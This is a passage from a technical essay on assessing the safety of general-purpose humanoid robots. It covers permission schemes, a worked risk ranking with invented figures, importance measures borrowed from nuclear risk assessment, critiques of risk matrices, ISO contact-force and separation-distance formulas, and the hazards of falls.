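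When something unexpected happens, the robot follows a fixed fallback sequence. It secures whatever it is holding, announces the problem, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. With the tea, it would first put the cup down. A robot that skips the sequence and solves the problem by luck still loses marks. This is a good rule because a lucky success in one room is little evidence that the robot will succeed in the next.

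A minor injury or near miss automatically suspends the robot's grant, and any harm to a vulnerable person automatically revokes it. The same small splash of tea would suspend the grant if it hit a warehouse worker and revoke it if it hit a frail resident. The automatic rule takes the decision away from a manager who may have a reason to play down the accident. It also gives staff a reason not to report small accidents, and Eide and Holt do not explain how they would prevent that.

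LEA is the top layer of a larger proposal. Wybe Labs also designed the two layers beneath it, a test of the AI model and a certificate for the complete robot. In an invented example, a meal-delivery robot averages 857 points but scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the assessors' minimum of 750, so it may start work only under supervision.

The scheme is untested. Wybe Labs presents the thresholds as proposals for discussion and acknowledges that no data show they are right. The company also has an interest in seeing its own scheme adopted. The paper cites only one work, on older people's perceptions of social robots, to support both its limits on physical contact and its rule about households. Perceptions matter, but they are a poor basis for deciding how closely to supervise a robot that helps a person out of a chair.

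Eide and Holt also argue that a robot's capability stays the same from site to site while its permission changes, which is only partly true. A robot that walks reliably on a concrete warehouse floor may trip on a rug, so moving it can change its capability as well as its permission. This is a better reason than theirs for refusing to apply evidence from institutions to homes, but the refusal still goes too far. A force sensor that drifts slowly over a year in a care home will probably drift at a similar rate in a home kitchen.

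The central difficulty for a general-purpose robot is deciding how broadly to define a class of task. If "fetching and carrying" is one class, 400 good hours with towels and magazines would qualify the robot to carry scalding tea. If hot drinks, medicines and glassware are separate classes, a care home with 20 classes would need 8,000 supervised hours, or about four years of one person's working time. The robot would also have no grant for a request that fits no class, which is safe but removes much of the reason for buying one.

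The problem is worse in private homes because each one is a separate site. If the care home's threshold applied and someone watched the robot for two hours a day, reaching it for a single class of task would take 200 days. Few people who bought a robot to save themselves work would supervise it for that long. The maker could supply remote supervisors instead, but they would need a view of the whole room and a connection fast enough to stop the robot in time, and the household would have to accept a stranger watching them on camera.

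## Ranking the capabilities at each stage

A maker with a long list of capabilities can't test them all equally thoroughly, so it needs to rank them by priority. The ranking should depend on where the robot will be deployed. The worked example below ranks the example robot's capabilities at each of the four deployment stages. All its frequencies and severities are invented, so it illustrates how a ranking works but isn't evidence of how dangerous real robots are.

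### Seven loss scenarios

The scenarios come from hazard analyses like those of the tea task. In one of them, an object can hurt someone after the robot has let go of it. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) gives an example in which a humanoid in a kindergarten puts a can 2 centimetres from the edge of a table, a child bumps the table, and the can falls.

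Each entry is the number of accidents that injure someone, per 1,000 robots per year, multiplied by a severity weight. A weight of 1 stands for an injury that needs only first aid, 10 for hospital treatment and full recovery, 100 for permanent disability and 1,000 for a death. The weight is an average over the possible outcomes of that scenario at that stage.

| Loss scenario | Test cell | Warehouse | Care home | Private home |
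|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls on someone | 1 × 10 = 10 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| An arm crushes or traps someone | 1 × 30 = 30 | 30 × 30 = 900 | 20 × 30 = 600 | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| An object falls on someone | 10 × 3 = 30 | 100 × 3 = 300 | 100 × 3 = 300 | 100 × 3 = 300 |
| A hot drink scalds someone | 0 | 0 | 120 × 10 = 1,200 | 600 × 3 = 1,800 |
| The robot hands over the wrong medicine | 0 | 0 | 2 × 100 = 200 | 60 × 30 = 1,800 |
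| A misheard instruction starts a fire | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 1 × 300 = 300 |
| An intruder takes control remotely | 0 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Total risk, R | 70 | 1,410 | 4,410 | 4,830 |

Some of the guesses are based on simple arithmetic. The rate of scalds at home is the earlier estimate of 0.6 a year per household. Care home residents are frailer, which would double the rate, but staff there put lids on the cups, which cuts it to a tenth. If each home robot fetches tablets five times a day and brings the wrong ones once in 3,000 trips, 1,000 robots would make about 600 mistakes a year. If one in ten of those mistakes harms somebody, that is about 60 injuries a year.

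In the test cell, nobody is near the robot while it works. The few injuries happen when engineers go in to repair it with its software off, or to reset the shelves, where a badly placed box might fall on them.

Each scenario depends on particular capabilities:

| Loss scenario | Hazard-creating capabilities | Protective capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Walking on two legs | Keeping balance, detecting people |
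| Crushing | Strong arms | Detecting people, feeling forces |
| Falling object | Strong arms | Feeling forces |
| Scald | Carrying hot drinks | Feeling forces |
| Wrong medicine | Handling medicines, acting on unlisted requests | Recognising danger |
| Fire | Acting on unlisted requests | Recognising danger |
| Intruder | Taking commands over a network | Checking who gives the orders |

An unlisted request is one that is not on a fixed list of tasks that the maker has analysed.

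### Two measures from nuclear safety

Total risk R is the sum of frequency times severity over all scenarios. The two measures that turn R into a ranking come from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely chains of events are and how bad their consequences would be. Nuclear engineers use such measures to decide which of a reactor's thousands of pumps, valves and procedures deserve the most care.

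The first is risk achievement worth, which Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. To calculate it, an analyst assumes that one component has failed, recalculates the risk, and divides the result by the original risk. A value of 3 means that losing the component would triple the risk. For the robot, the "component" is a protective capability.

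The second measure is the share of the risk that would disappear if a contributor were removed. In *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) call it fractional contribution. They recommend it over the closely related Fussell-Vesely measure for setting priorities, partly because it extends easily to groups of contributors. Here it applies to hazard-creating capabilities, which the maker could remove.

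Nuclear analysts usually calculate these measures from the frequency of a single bad outcome, such as damage to the reactor core. In *Development of a Burden Importance Measure for Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, Kim and Lee (2026) use a quantity closer to R. They weight the probability of each simulated reactor accident by how far the cooling water drops, add up the results, and calculate risk achievement worth from the total.

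Applying either measure to a robot's capabilities is an illustration, not established practice. Analysts have records of how often valves stick. But Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a neural network can't be divided into components with known failure rates. An analyst can test "recognising danger" as a behaviour but can't look up how often it fails.

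The calculation also requires an estimate of how much each protective capability achieves now. Suppose keeping balance prevents 19 falls in 20, so that without it the robot would fall 20 times as often. In the care home, falls would then contribute 40,000 to R instead of 2,000. R would rise from 4,410 to 42,410, giving a risk achievement worth of 42,410 ÷ 4,410, or 9.6. The factor of 20 is a guess, as are the other multipliers.

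| Protective capability | Accidents multiply by | Test cell | Warehouse | Care home | Private home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting people | 10 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Keeping balance | 20 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Feeling forces | 3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Recognising danger | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Checking who gives the orders | 100 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Removing a hazard-creating capability means replacing it with a realistic substitute where one exists. A wheeled base that stays upright without power would replace the legs, and arms that can lift only about a kilogram would replace the strong ones. The example optimistically assumes that these substitutes would prevent all the accidents in question.

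| Hazard-creating capability | Test cell | Warehouse | Care home | Private home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 14% | 14% | 45% | 6% |
| Strong arms | 86% | 85% | 20% | 12% |
| Carrying hot drinks | 0% | 0% | 27% | 37% |
| Handling medicines | 0% | 0% | 5% | 37% |
| Acting on unlisted requests | 0% | 0% | 7% | 43% |
| Taking commands over a network | 0% | 1% | Under 1% | 1% |

The shares for the private home add up to more than 100% because giving the wrong medicine requires two of the capabilities, and removing either would prevent it.

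### Why the order changes

In the test cell, losing most of the protective capabilities makes no difference, because the fence, the overhead line and the engineers provide the protection instead. Feeling forces is the exception, since a robot that can't tell whether a box is resting firmly on a shelf may leave it where an engineer could accidentally knock it off.

The warehouse no longer has a fence, and detecting people becomes by far the most important protection. It guards against falls and crushing, which together make up 78% of the risk there. Recognising danger scores 1.0, since the robot only carries known goods.

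Keeping balance ranks first when the robot moves from the warehouse to the care home. The robot falls on people as often as it did in the warehouse, 20 times a year per 1,000 robots, but a fall that bruises a warehouse worker may break a resident's hip. The severity weight therefore rises from 10 to 100, and the share of the risk that comes from walking on two legs triples. Because care homes have lifts and level floors, a maker might well ask whether the care home version needs legs.

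In the private home, recognising danger rises from fourth place to first because the home has no locked medicine cupboard, chart or nurse, and anyone can ask the robot for anything. Falls matter less than in the care home because most people in most households are sturdier, though a family with a frail grandparent would need its own column.

Detecting people still matters at home, even though its score there is only 2.1. The scores are ratios, and R is more than three times as large at home as in the warehouse, so the same increase in R gives a lower score at home. Losing the capability at home would add 5,400 to R, almost four times the warehouse's total. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* allows analysts to express risk achievement worth as either a ratio or a difference. The ratio is good for comparing capabilities within a stage, and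 the difference is better for comparing one capability across stages.

Risk achievement worth also partly reflects how well a capability already works, because people depend most on protections that rarely fail, so a high value doesn't mean that the capability needs improving. Vesely and colleagues therefore recommended using risk achievement worth to decide what to keep reliable and risk reduction worth to decide what to improve. At home, the two measures give very different results. Feeling forces ranks fourth by risk achievement worth, but R would fall by half if the robot felt forces perfectly and that prevented every accident linked to that capability in the table. Perfect balance would reduce R by only 6%.

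### Which ranks survive a bad guess

The frequencies could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and some by a factor of ten. The table shows what happens to the ranking when the guesses that most raise each top-ranked capability's position are too high, and when intruders are more common than guessed.

| Change to one guess | Wrong by a factor of 3 | Wrong by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crushing accidents in the warehouse | Detecting people stays first | Keeping balance takes over |
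| Fewer falls onto people in the care home | Keeping balance stays first | Keeping balance drops to third |
| Fewer medicine injuries in the private home | Recognising danger stays first | Recognising danger drops to fourth |
| More intruders in the private home | Checking orders rises from fifth to second | Checking orders takes first place |

Changing any single frequency by a factor of three, up or down, does not change the top protective capability at any stage, but two errors at once can. For example, if falls in the care home are three times rarer than assumed and crushing accidents are three times more common, detecting people replaces keeping balance as the top capability.

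The ranking depends as much on the multipliers as on the frequencies. If the robot's balance prevents 90% of falls instead of 95%, detecting people ranks first in the care home too. A maker can measure this percentage by pushing the robot a few hundred times in a test cell.

The capabilities ranked second to fourth at home are effectively tied, because the inputs are too rough to separate scores of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. The rank of checking orders is unknown, so its fifth place is not reassuring. It moves from last to first over a plausible range of inputs, and there is no long record of people breaking into household humanoids.

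The ranks of the hazard-creating capabilities are less stable. Dividing the guessed frequency of falls by three puts hot drinks first in the care home, and doing the same for medicine injuries puts them first in the private home. Strong arms are the exception, staying first in both the test cell and the warehouse when any single frequency changes by a factor of three.

The most useful result is often a break-even point, the value at which the ranking changes. For example, recognising danger ranks first in the home as long as the wrong medicine injures more than about 11 people a year per 1,000 robots. An analyst may have no idea whether the true figure is 40 or 80 but still be fairly confident that it is above 11.

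### Multiplying scores that are only ranks

Many safety engineers distrust calculations like this, with some reason. The usual tool for ranking risks is the risk matrix, a grid with frequency along one side and severity along the other. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Matrices can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller one. When frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe, as is roughly the case in private homes, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

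The trouble gets worse when people multiply the scores. Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so a severity of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. A US military matrix rates the second as the higher risk, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week.

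The same thing happens with the home robot. Frequencies could score 2 starting at one accident a year, 3 at ten and 4 at a hundred, and the severity weights 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 could score 1 to 5. A fall would then score 3 × 4 = 12 and a scald 4 × 2 = 8, although scalds contribute six times as much to R as falls. A wrong medicine would also score 12, although it too contributes six times as much as falls. If there were nine falls a year instead of ten, the fall's score would drop to 8.

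FMEA has the same weakness when analysts multiply severity, occurrence and detection into a "risk priority number". The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses these numbers but acknowledges that they are not a reliable way to set priorities. Krisper asks why a hazard should count as less severe just because someone can detect it.

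The formal objection doesn't apply to R because its inputs are quantities. Sixty accidents are ten times as many as six, and a weight of 30 is supposed to mean three times as bad as 10. Multiplying them is therefore valid, though the inputs may still be wrong. The weights also reflect a moral judgement that one death is as bad as 1,000 injuries needing first aid. A maker should publish this judgement and expect people to dispute it.

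Using measurements also requires judgement. To rely less on expert opinion, Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, scored danger from a robot's distance, its speed and the direction a worker's head was facing. They still had to decide how much each measure should count, and gave head direction twice the weight of the others.

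Krisper proposes estimating ranges on real scales and carrying the uncertainty through to the result. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where there are few records. For the robot, an analyst could draw each frequency at random from its range a few thousand times and report how often each capability comes first. A result such as "first in 70% of runs" would show the uncertainty that a single ranking leaves out.

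Matrices may remain in use despite these problems, because people need some way to see the results. For this reason, *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, builds a modified matrix even though it lists several weaknesses of matrices. Better labels may help a little. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found that a matrix did not always work better than plain text, but that people understood one better when its labels grew by multiplication, as the underlying scale did. Labels of 1, 10 and 100 are therefore probably better than 1, 2 and 3 for such a scale.

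### Rare disasters in a sum

In the private home column, one fire a year and 100 falling objects a year each contribute 300, though hardly anyone would regard them as equally important. Haimes, in *Water System Complexity and the Misuse of Modeling and Optimization*, raises the same objection using the example of polluted groundwater. A one-in-ten chance of 2 parts per billion of a solvent and a one-in-100,000 chance of 20,000 parts per billion both add 0.2 parts per billion to the expected level, but only the second would be a catastrophe.

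Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reject the formula behind R for this reason. They describe risk as probability "and" consequence, not probability "times" consequence, and argue that no single number can represent it. They define it as the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. An analyst can use the list to draw a curve showing how often to expect damage of at least a given size.

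The example supports them. The care home and the private home have nearly the same R, 4,410 and 4,830, so a manager who looked only at R would miss that the private home's severe accidents are rarer but worse. If we count only scenarios with an average weight of at least 100, the care home has 22.2 accidents a year, with an average weight of about 100, and the private home has 1.3, with an average weight of about 250.

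One reply is to rank by worst severity first, using the severe scenarios alone to calculate the ranking and the others only to break ties. In the care home, keeping balance and detecting people still come first and second. In the private home, only the fire and intruder scenarios are severe, and checking orders moves from last to first with a score of 10.0, just ahead of recognising danger at 9.2. Recognising danger ranks near the top in the private home by either method, which is a better reason to trust its rank than the earlier score of 4.9 alone.

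A maker that ranked capabilities strictly by severity would spend its whole budget on a one-in-a-million fire while hundreds of people scalded themselves. The ranking also depends on where the line between severity levels falls, and grave cases can be missed when harms are placed by their average. A scald at home has an average weight of 3, but on the earlier estimate one in 20 is grave, which makes 30 grave scalds a year. Haimes suggests reporting the average harm of the extreme cases next to the overall average and letting decision-makers weigh the two. I think robot hazard analyses should likewise give two rankings and explain where they disagree.

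### Missing scenarios and combined failures

A scenario that nobody listed contributes nothing to R. Kaplan and Garrick answer this criticism by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This makes the total more complete but doesn't improve the ranking. If an analyst adds 1,000 to R for unknown accidents, every score shrinks but the order stays the same, because nobody knows which capabilities those accidents would involve.

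One omission from the table can change the ranking a great deal. Unlocking doors is not in the table, so its share of the risk is zero at every stage. Suppose that robots in the care home let confused residents out into the street, causing five injuries a year with an average weight of 300. The new row would add 1,500 and put unlocking doors in second place, with 25% of the risk. A maker should therefore mark a capability with no score as unexamined instead of ranking it last.

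*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, similarly warns that leaving out fires or human error distorts the measures for reactors. It also criticises operators' cut-offs. In some applications, a component counts as highly significant if its risk achievement worth is above 2 and its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005, or if either measure is very high alone. Other operators use different numbers, and nobody knew how these choices related to the actual risk of an accident.

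The committee was also concerned that a group of components can be important even when each one looks unimportant. The effect can be large for protective capabilities. In the care home, losing the ability to detect people multiplies R by 6.3, and losing balance multiplies it by 9.6. Losing both multiplies it by 92, because the robot falls 20 times as often and no longer keeps its distance from anyone it might fall on. The two could easily fail together. A dark corridor can hide both a resident and a rug, and a crash of the main computer could disable everything at once. So after ranking single capabilities, an analyst should calculate the effect of losing pairs that share a sensor, a computer or a piece of software.

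Removing a hazard-creating capability can also move harm instead of preventing it. If the robot is not allowed to carry hot drinks, R falls by 27% in the care home, where staff will bring the tea. R falls by 37% in a private home, but a person with a tremor may then carry the kettle themselves. R includes only harm that involves the robot, and a maker has little incentive to count the rest.

### What to test, limit or withhold

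A ranking is useful for deciding where to spend effort before the next stage. It doesn't show that a robot is safe enough, because even the lowest-ranked capability may carry an unacceptable risk.

The protective capabilities ranked near the top need the most rigorous testing, and retesting after each software update. The example robot needs this testing for detecting people before it works in the warehouse, for balance before the care home, and for recognising danger before the private home. Where a rank depends on a doubtful guess, the cheapest next step may be to improve the guess. For example, hiring attackers to spend a few weeks trying to take over the robot would improve the estimate for checking orders more than further calculation would.

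Hazard-creating capabilities with a large share are candidates for limits. If lids cut scalds at home by 90%, as assumed for the care home, R falls by a third and people can still have tea. A limit like this is usually better than a ban because the owner keeps the capability they paid for.

Handling medicines at home is a good service to withhold, because it accounts for 37% of the risk and most buyers could manage without it. Withholding it lowers R from 4,830 to 3,030 and moves recognising danger from first place to last by risk achievement worth. The maker would still have to test whether the robot recognises a hot heater, since fire is one of the two remaining severe scenarios. But it could postpone the medicine tests until it wanted to offer that service, and spend the time on balance and detecting people, which would then rank highest.

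## Contact, stopping and falling

Detecting a person prevents an injury only if the robot then responds. It can move slowly enough that a collision does little harm, or stop before anyone reaches it. Engineers developed both safeguards for robot arms bolted to the floor, and both rely on assumptions that may not hold for a robot that has legs and picks up whatever people ask it to.

### Limiting the force of a contact

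ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that work beside people, sets the largest force a robot may exert on each part of the body. Engineers have to turn that force into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the limit from a model in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the flesh between them is a spring. The model uses these quantities:

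- v is the robot's speed relative to the person just before contact, in metres per second.
- F is the largest permitted force, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre.
- mᵣ and mₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, in kilograms. An effective mass is the mass that actually takes part in the collision.
- μ is the reduced mass, mᵣmₕ ÷ (mᵣ + mₕ), which is always smaller than either effective mass.

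The derivation has four steps:

1. The robot hits a body part that is at rest. The flesh compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is mᵣv ÷ (mᵣ + mₕ).
2. At that moment, the two masses together have ½μv² less kinetic energy than the robot had before the contact.
3. The compressed flesh holds the missing energy. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F² ÷ 2k.
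4. Setting ½μv² equal to F² ÷ 2k gives the highest permitted speed, v = F ÷ √(μk).

The force peaks when the flesh is most compressed, so it makes no difference how far the robot bounces back afterwards.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms for the chest. ISO/TS 15066 allows 280 newtons, twice that force, if the contact lasts less than half a second. It estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole load.

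Suppose the example robot stands still and swings a load into someone's chest with both arms, which together have a mass of 8 kilograms (another invented figure). When the robot walks, its whole body moves at the same speed. The last two rows use the full mass because halving it makes sense for an arm with a fixed base but not for a walking body.

| Movement | Load | mᵣ | μ | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
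| Arms only | Cup, 0.4 kg | 4.4 kg | 4.0 kg | 0.89 m/s |
| Arms only | Box, 10 kg | 14 kg | 10.4 kg | 0.55 m/s |
| Walking | Cup, 0.4 kg | 60.4 kg | 24.1 kg | 0.36 m/s |
| Walking | Box, 10 kg | 70 kg | 25.5 kg | 0.35 m/s |

A heavier load can therefore invalidate an old speed limit. If the maker set the arms' limit at 0.89 metres per second when the robot carried only cups, the box would hit the chest at that speed with about 450 newtons, even though the software and the arms had not changed. The robot's walking speed of 1 metre per second is almost three times its limit with either load, so force limiting alone cannot protect someone the robot walks into.

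The permitted speed also depends on whether the person can move away. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits for the back of the hand of 280 newtons in the first half second and 140 after that. A free hand is so light that the robot pushes it aside, so the arms could move at about 1.4 metres per second with either load. A hand lying on a table can't recoil, so the reduced mass equals the robot's effective mass. The pressure may also last, so the lower force limit applies. The permitted speed drops to 0.24 metres per second with the cup and 0.14 with the box. ISO/TS 15066 does not include this case in its collision model, and Zanella and colleagues recommend that engineers calculate it separately.

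The specification limits pressure as well as force, so shape also matters. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses a limit of 2.4 million pascals for brief contact with the chest, or 240 newtons on a square centimetre. If the box touches the chest with a corner of a quarter of a square centimetre, the limit is 60 newtons, and the arms must slow to 0.12 metres per second. The robot in that paper stops near a person's head, because the specification does not allow contact there. This is awkward for a robot that serves tea to people in armchairs, because their heads are at about the height of its hands.

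Force limiting therefore depends on the robot being able to determine how heavy and how sharp its load is, and which part of a person it might hit. In a factory, an engineer determines these once for each job, but a general-purpose robot has to do so each time it picks something up.

Engineers can also raise the permitted speed by reducing the robot's effective mass. A robot with spare joints can take a posture that puts less mass behind a likely collision. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm yield as if it were lighter, which allowed higher speeds in their simulations. But the speed limit then depends on software working at the moment of impact.

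Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes the contact limits unchanged. They may still change, because a revision of the body data began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*. The force and pressure limits come largely from a study of 100 healthy adults, who reported when slowly increasing pressure began to hurt. Pain usually starts well before injury, so the limits are cautious for a warehouse worker. They are much weaker evidence of what is safe for a toddler or a care home resident with thin skin and brittle bones.

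### Keeping a distance

The other safeguard stops the robot before anyone can touch it. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, tells engineers how far from the danger a sensor must detect someone. The formula in its familiar form is

S = K × T + C

where S is the distance in millimetres, K is the speed at which the person approaches, T is the time from detection until the machine is safe, and C allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts. For a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts it, C is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object it reliably detects.

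For example, a fixed arm might stop in 0.3 seconds and stand behind a curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres. An engineer first sets K to 2,000 millimetres per second, the speed of a reaching hand, and gets a minimum distance of 600 + 128 = 728 millimetres. Because this is more than 500 millimetres, the engineer may use walking speed instead, 1,600 millimetres per second. The curtain must then be at least 480 + 128 = 608 millimetres from the arm.

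The current edition, from November 2024, keeps both speeds, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. It replaces C with two terms, one for reach and one for factors such as measurement error and worn brakes. It also adds a term for a machine that moves towards the person while stopping, which is needed for a walking robot but not for a fixed arm.

The formula works only if the sensor reliably detects people and T is known. Light curtains detect people reliably, but they are fixed in place. A robot that walks through a building has to carry its sensors, and a neural network that recognises people in camera images does not have a light curtain's safety rating.

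The formula also makes assumptions about people. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards* (2024) covers only people aged 14 and over, and excludes anyone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine. These restrictions are reasonable in a factory, but they leave out the children in a private home.

### Safety functions and stop categories

A safety function is a job that a control system does to protect people, such as stopping the robot when someone breaks a light beam. Engineers divide this one into detection by the sensor, evaluation by a safety controller, and reaction by whatever stops the machine.

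A performance level, from a to e, grades how rarely a safety function fails dangerously, for instance by not stopping the robot when it should. To estimate the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, an engineer considers whether the system has a backup channel, how long its parts last, what share of dangerous faults it detects by itself, and whether one cause, such as overheating, could disable both channels. For level e, the highest, this probability must be below one in 10 million. On a parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), similar failure rates correspond to SIL 3.

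A separate set of categories describes how a machine stops:

| Stop category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, and then the power goes off |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control, and the power stays on |

A category 0 stop is the easiest to trust because two heavy-duty switches can cut the power even if the software has crashed, and a machine without power normally stays still.

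### When cutting the power causes a fall

A two-legged robot without power falls over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The robot's safe state is therefore standing still and balanced, which requires working motors, sensors and software. Safety standards instead assume that a machine becomes harmless when it loses power, a mismatch that Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

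Stopping harder does not always make a walking robot safer either, because a robot that halts too abruptly may tip over. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first, so its stopping time depends on when in its stride someone breaks the beam. Pilz says engineers who measure T use the highest of ten measurements. If the slowest stops occur only in a particular 5% of the stride, ten tests at random moments have about a 60% chance of missing that part entirely.

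ISO's standard for self-balancing robots is still a draft, so Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined how far existing methods could be applied. In their August 2026 study, a Unitree G1 humanoid carries a one-inch cube from one workstation to another inside a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks the beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends the robot a stop command by radio. The robot must then stand still until a person resets the system. It must also stop if the radio link fails.

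All the equipment for detection and evaluation consists of certified components, but nobody has yet calculated a failure rate for this particular cell. Ding and colleagues instead cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop on an ordinary machine:

| Part of the reference design | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 |
| Evaluation | 5.0 |
| Reaction (two switches that cut the power) | 1.45 |
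| Total | 7.35 |

The total is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation, which meets performance level e. The humanoid's cell replaces the two switches with the radio link, a program on the robot's own computer and the software that keeps the robot balanced. The onboard computer has no safety rating, and nobody has established a failure rate for the balancing software. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim a performance level for the whole cell.

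The missing figure could easily account for most of the total. If someone breaks the beam once a day, and the robot falls or keeps walking one time in 1,000, the system would fail about every three years, even with a perfect light curtain.

The timing budget also shows how much depends on the robot:

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The light curtain reacts | 11 |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
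| The safety controller processes it | 15–40 |
| The radio carries the command | 30–39 |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5–20 |
| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, and the last two steps, which happen inside the robot, account for roughly 90% of that. The total could reach almost 1.3 seconds, because the system allows the radio up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost.

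With a T of 1.1 seconds and the same 30-millimetre curtain, S is 1,760 + 128 = 1,888 millimetres, about three times the distance for the fixed arm. This is longer than the cell's shorter side, and the slower radio figure would add another quarter of a metre. Ding and colleagues don't publish a separation distance for their cell.

The study gives a formula for the reaction distance, which is how far the robot travels before it stops, but no value. At 1 metre per second, the example robot would travel 0.1 metres before it began to brake and another 0.5 metres if it then slowed evenly over one second, for a total of 0.6 metres. The study's formula gives a more cautious 1.6 metres, because it multiplies the speed by the full 1.1-second stopping time and then adds the braking distance. Even with the lower figure, the robot has to detect a walking adult about 2.4 metres away, before any allowance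 for reach or sensor error. In a corridor with a corner or a half-open door, it often won't be able to detect someone that far away.

In the main physical test, the team broke the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of 20 on average would still have a 54% chance of getting through all 12 trials without falling. Results for stopping distances and false alarms are still to come.

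Ding and colleagues also leave the stop's category open, saying tentatively that it resembles category 1. But if the power stays on indefinitely so that the robot can balance, the stop seems closer to category 2, which the rules for emergency stops do not permit. A stop in which the robot knelt or sat down before its power went off would fit category 1 much better, though the robot would take longer to become safe.

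### How much energy a fall releases

Falls appear to be a large part of what goes wrong with humanoids. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) lists 126 events, drawn from research papers, industrial reports and online videos, in which a humanoid endangered people. A fall onto a person was the most common type, with 18 events, followed by a blow from an arm or torso, with 15. These counts don't show how often robots fall per hour of work, and people may be more likely to post a video of a fall than of a pinched finger.

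If the example robot's 60 kilograms are spread evenly along its height, its centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor. Falling flat then releases mgh = 60 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 470 joules. Its kinetic energy when it walks into something at full speed without a load is 30 joules. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at nearly 7 metres per second.

In the contact model, a chest that presses back with 280 newtons stores 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. The fall releases 300 times as much. A person underneath would absorb only part of this energy, because some goes into the floor and the robot's own body, and the robot may hit them before it has fallen far. But if the robot's head strikes someone sitting in an armchair with their head 1.2 metres above the floor, the fall has already released about 120 joules. Reducing the walking speed hardly changes the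 energy of the fall, because nearly all of it comes from the robot's height.

A fall also leaves little time to react. In the videos Wen used to model a fall onto a person, about 1.2 seconds passed between a foot slipping and a sideways lurch. The G1 may need about that long to carry out a stop command.

### Remedies for falls

A wheeled base that stays upright without power is the most complete remedy, because cutting the power becomes safe again and engineers can use ordinary switches with known failure rates. The robot can still tip over at a doorstep or while reaching too far with a heavy load, but engineers can calculate the limits at which it tips, and those limits don't depend on software reacting in time. The main drawback is that the robot can't climb stairs. It can also run into people, so it still needs the speed limits and separation distances.

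Halving the robot's mass halves the energy of a fall to about 235 joules, which is still 150 times the limit from the chest model. Halving every dimension would give a robot 0.8 metres tall with a mass of 7.5 kilograms, and its fall would release about 29 joules. However, a robot this small couldn't lift a 10-kilogram box or reach most kitchen shelves.

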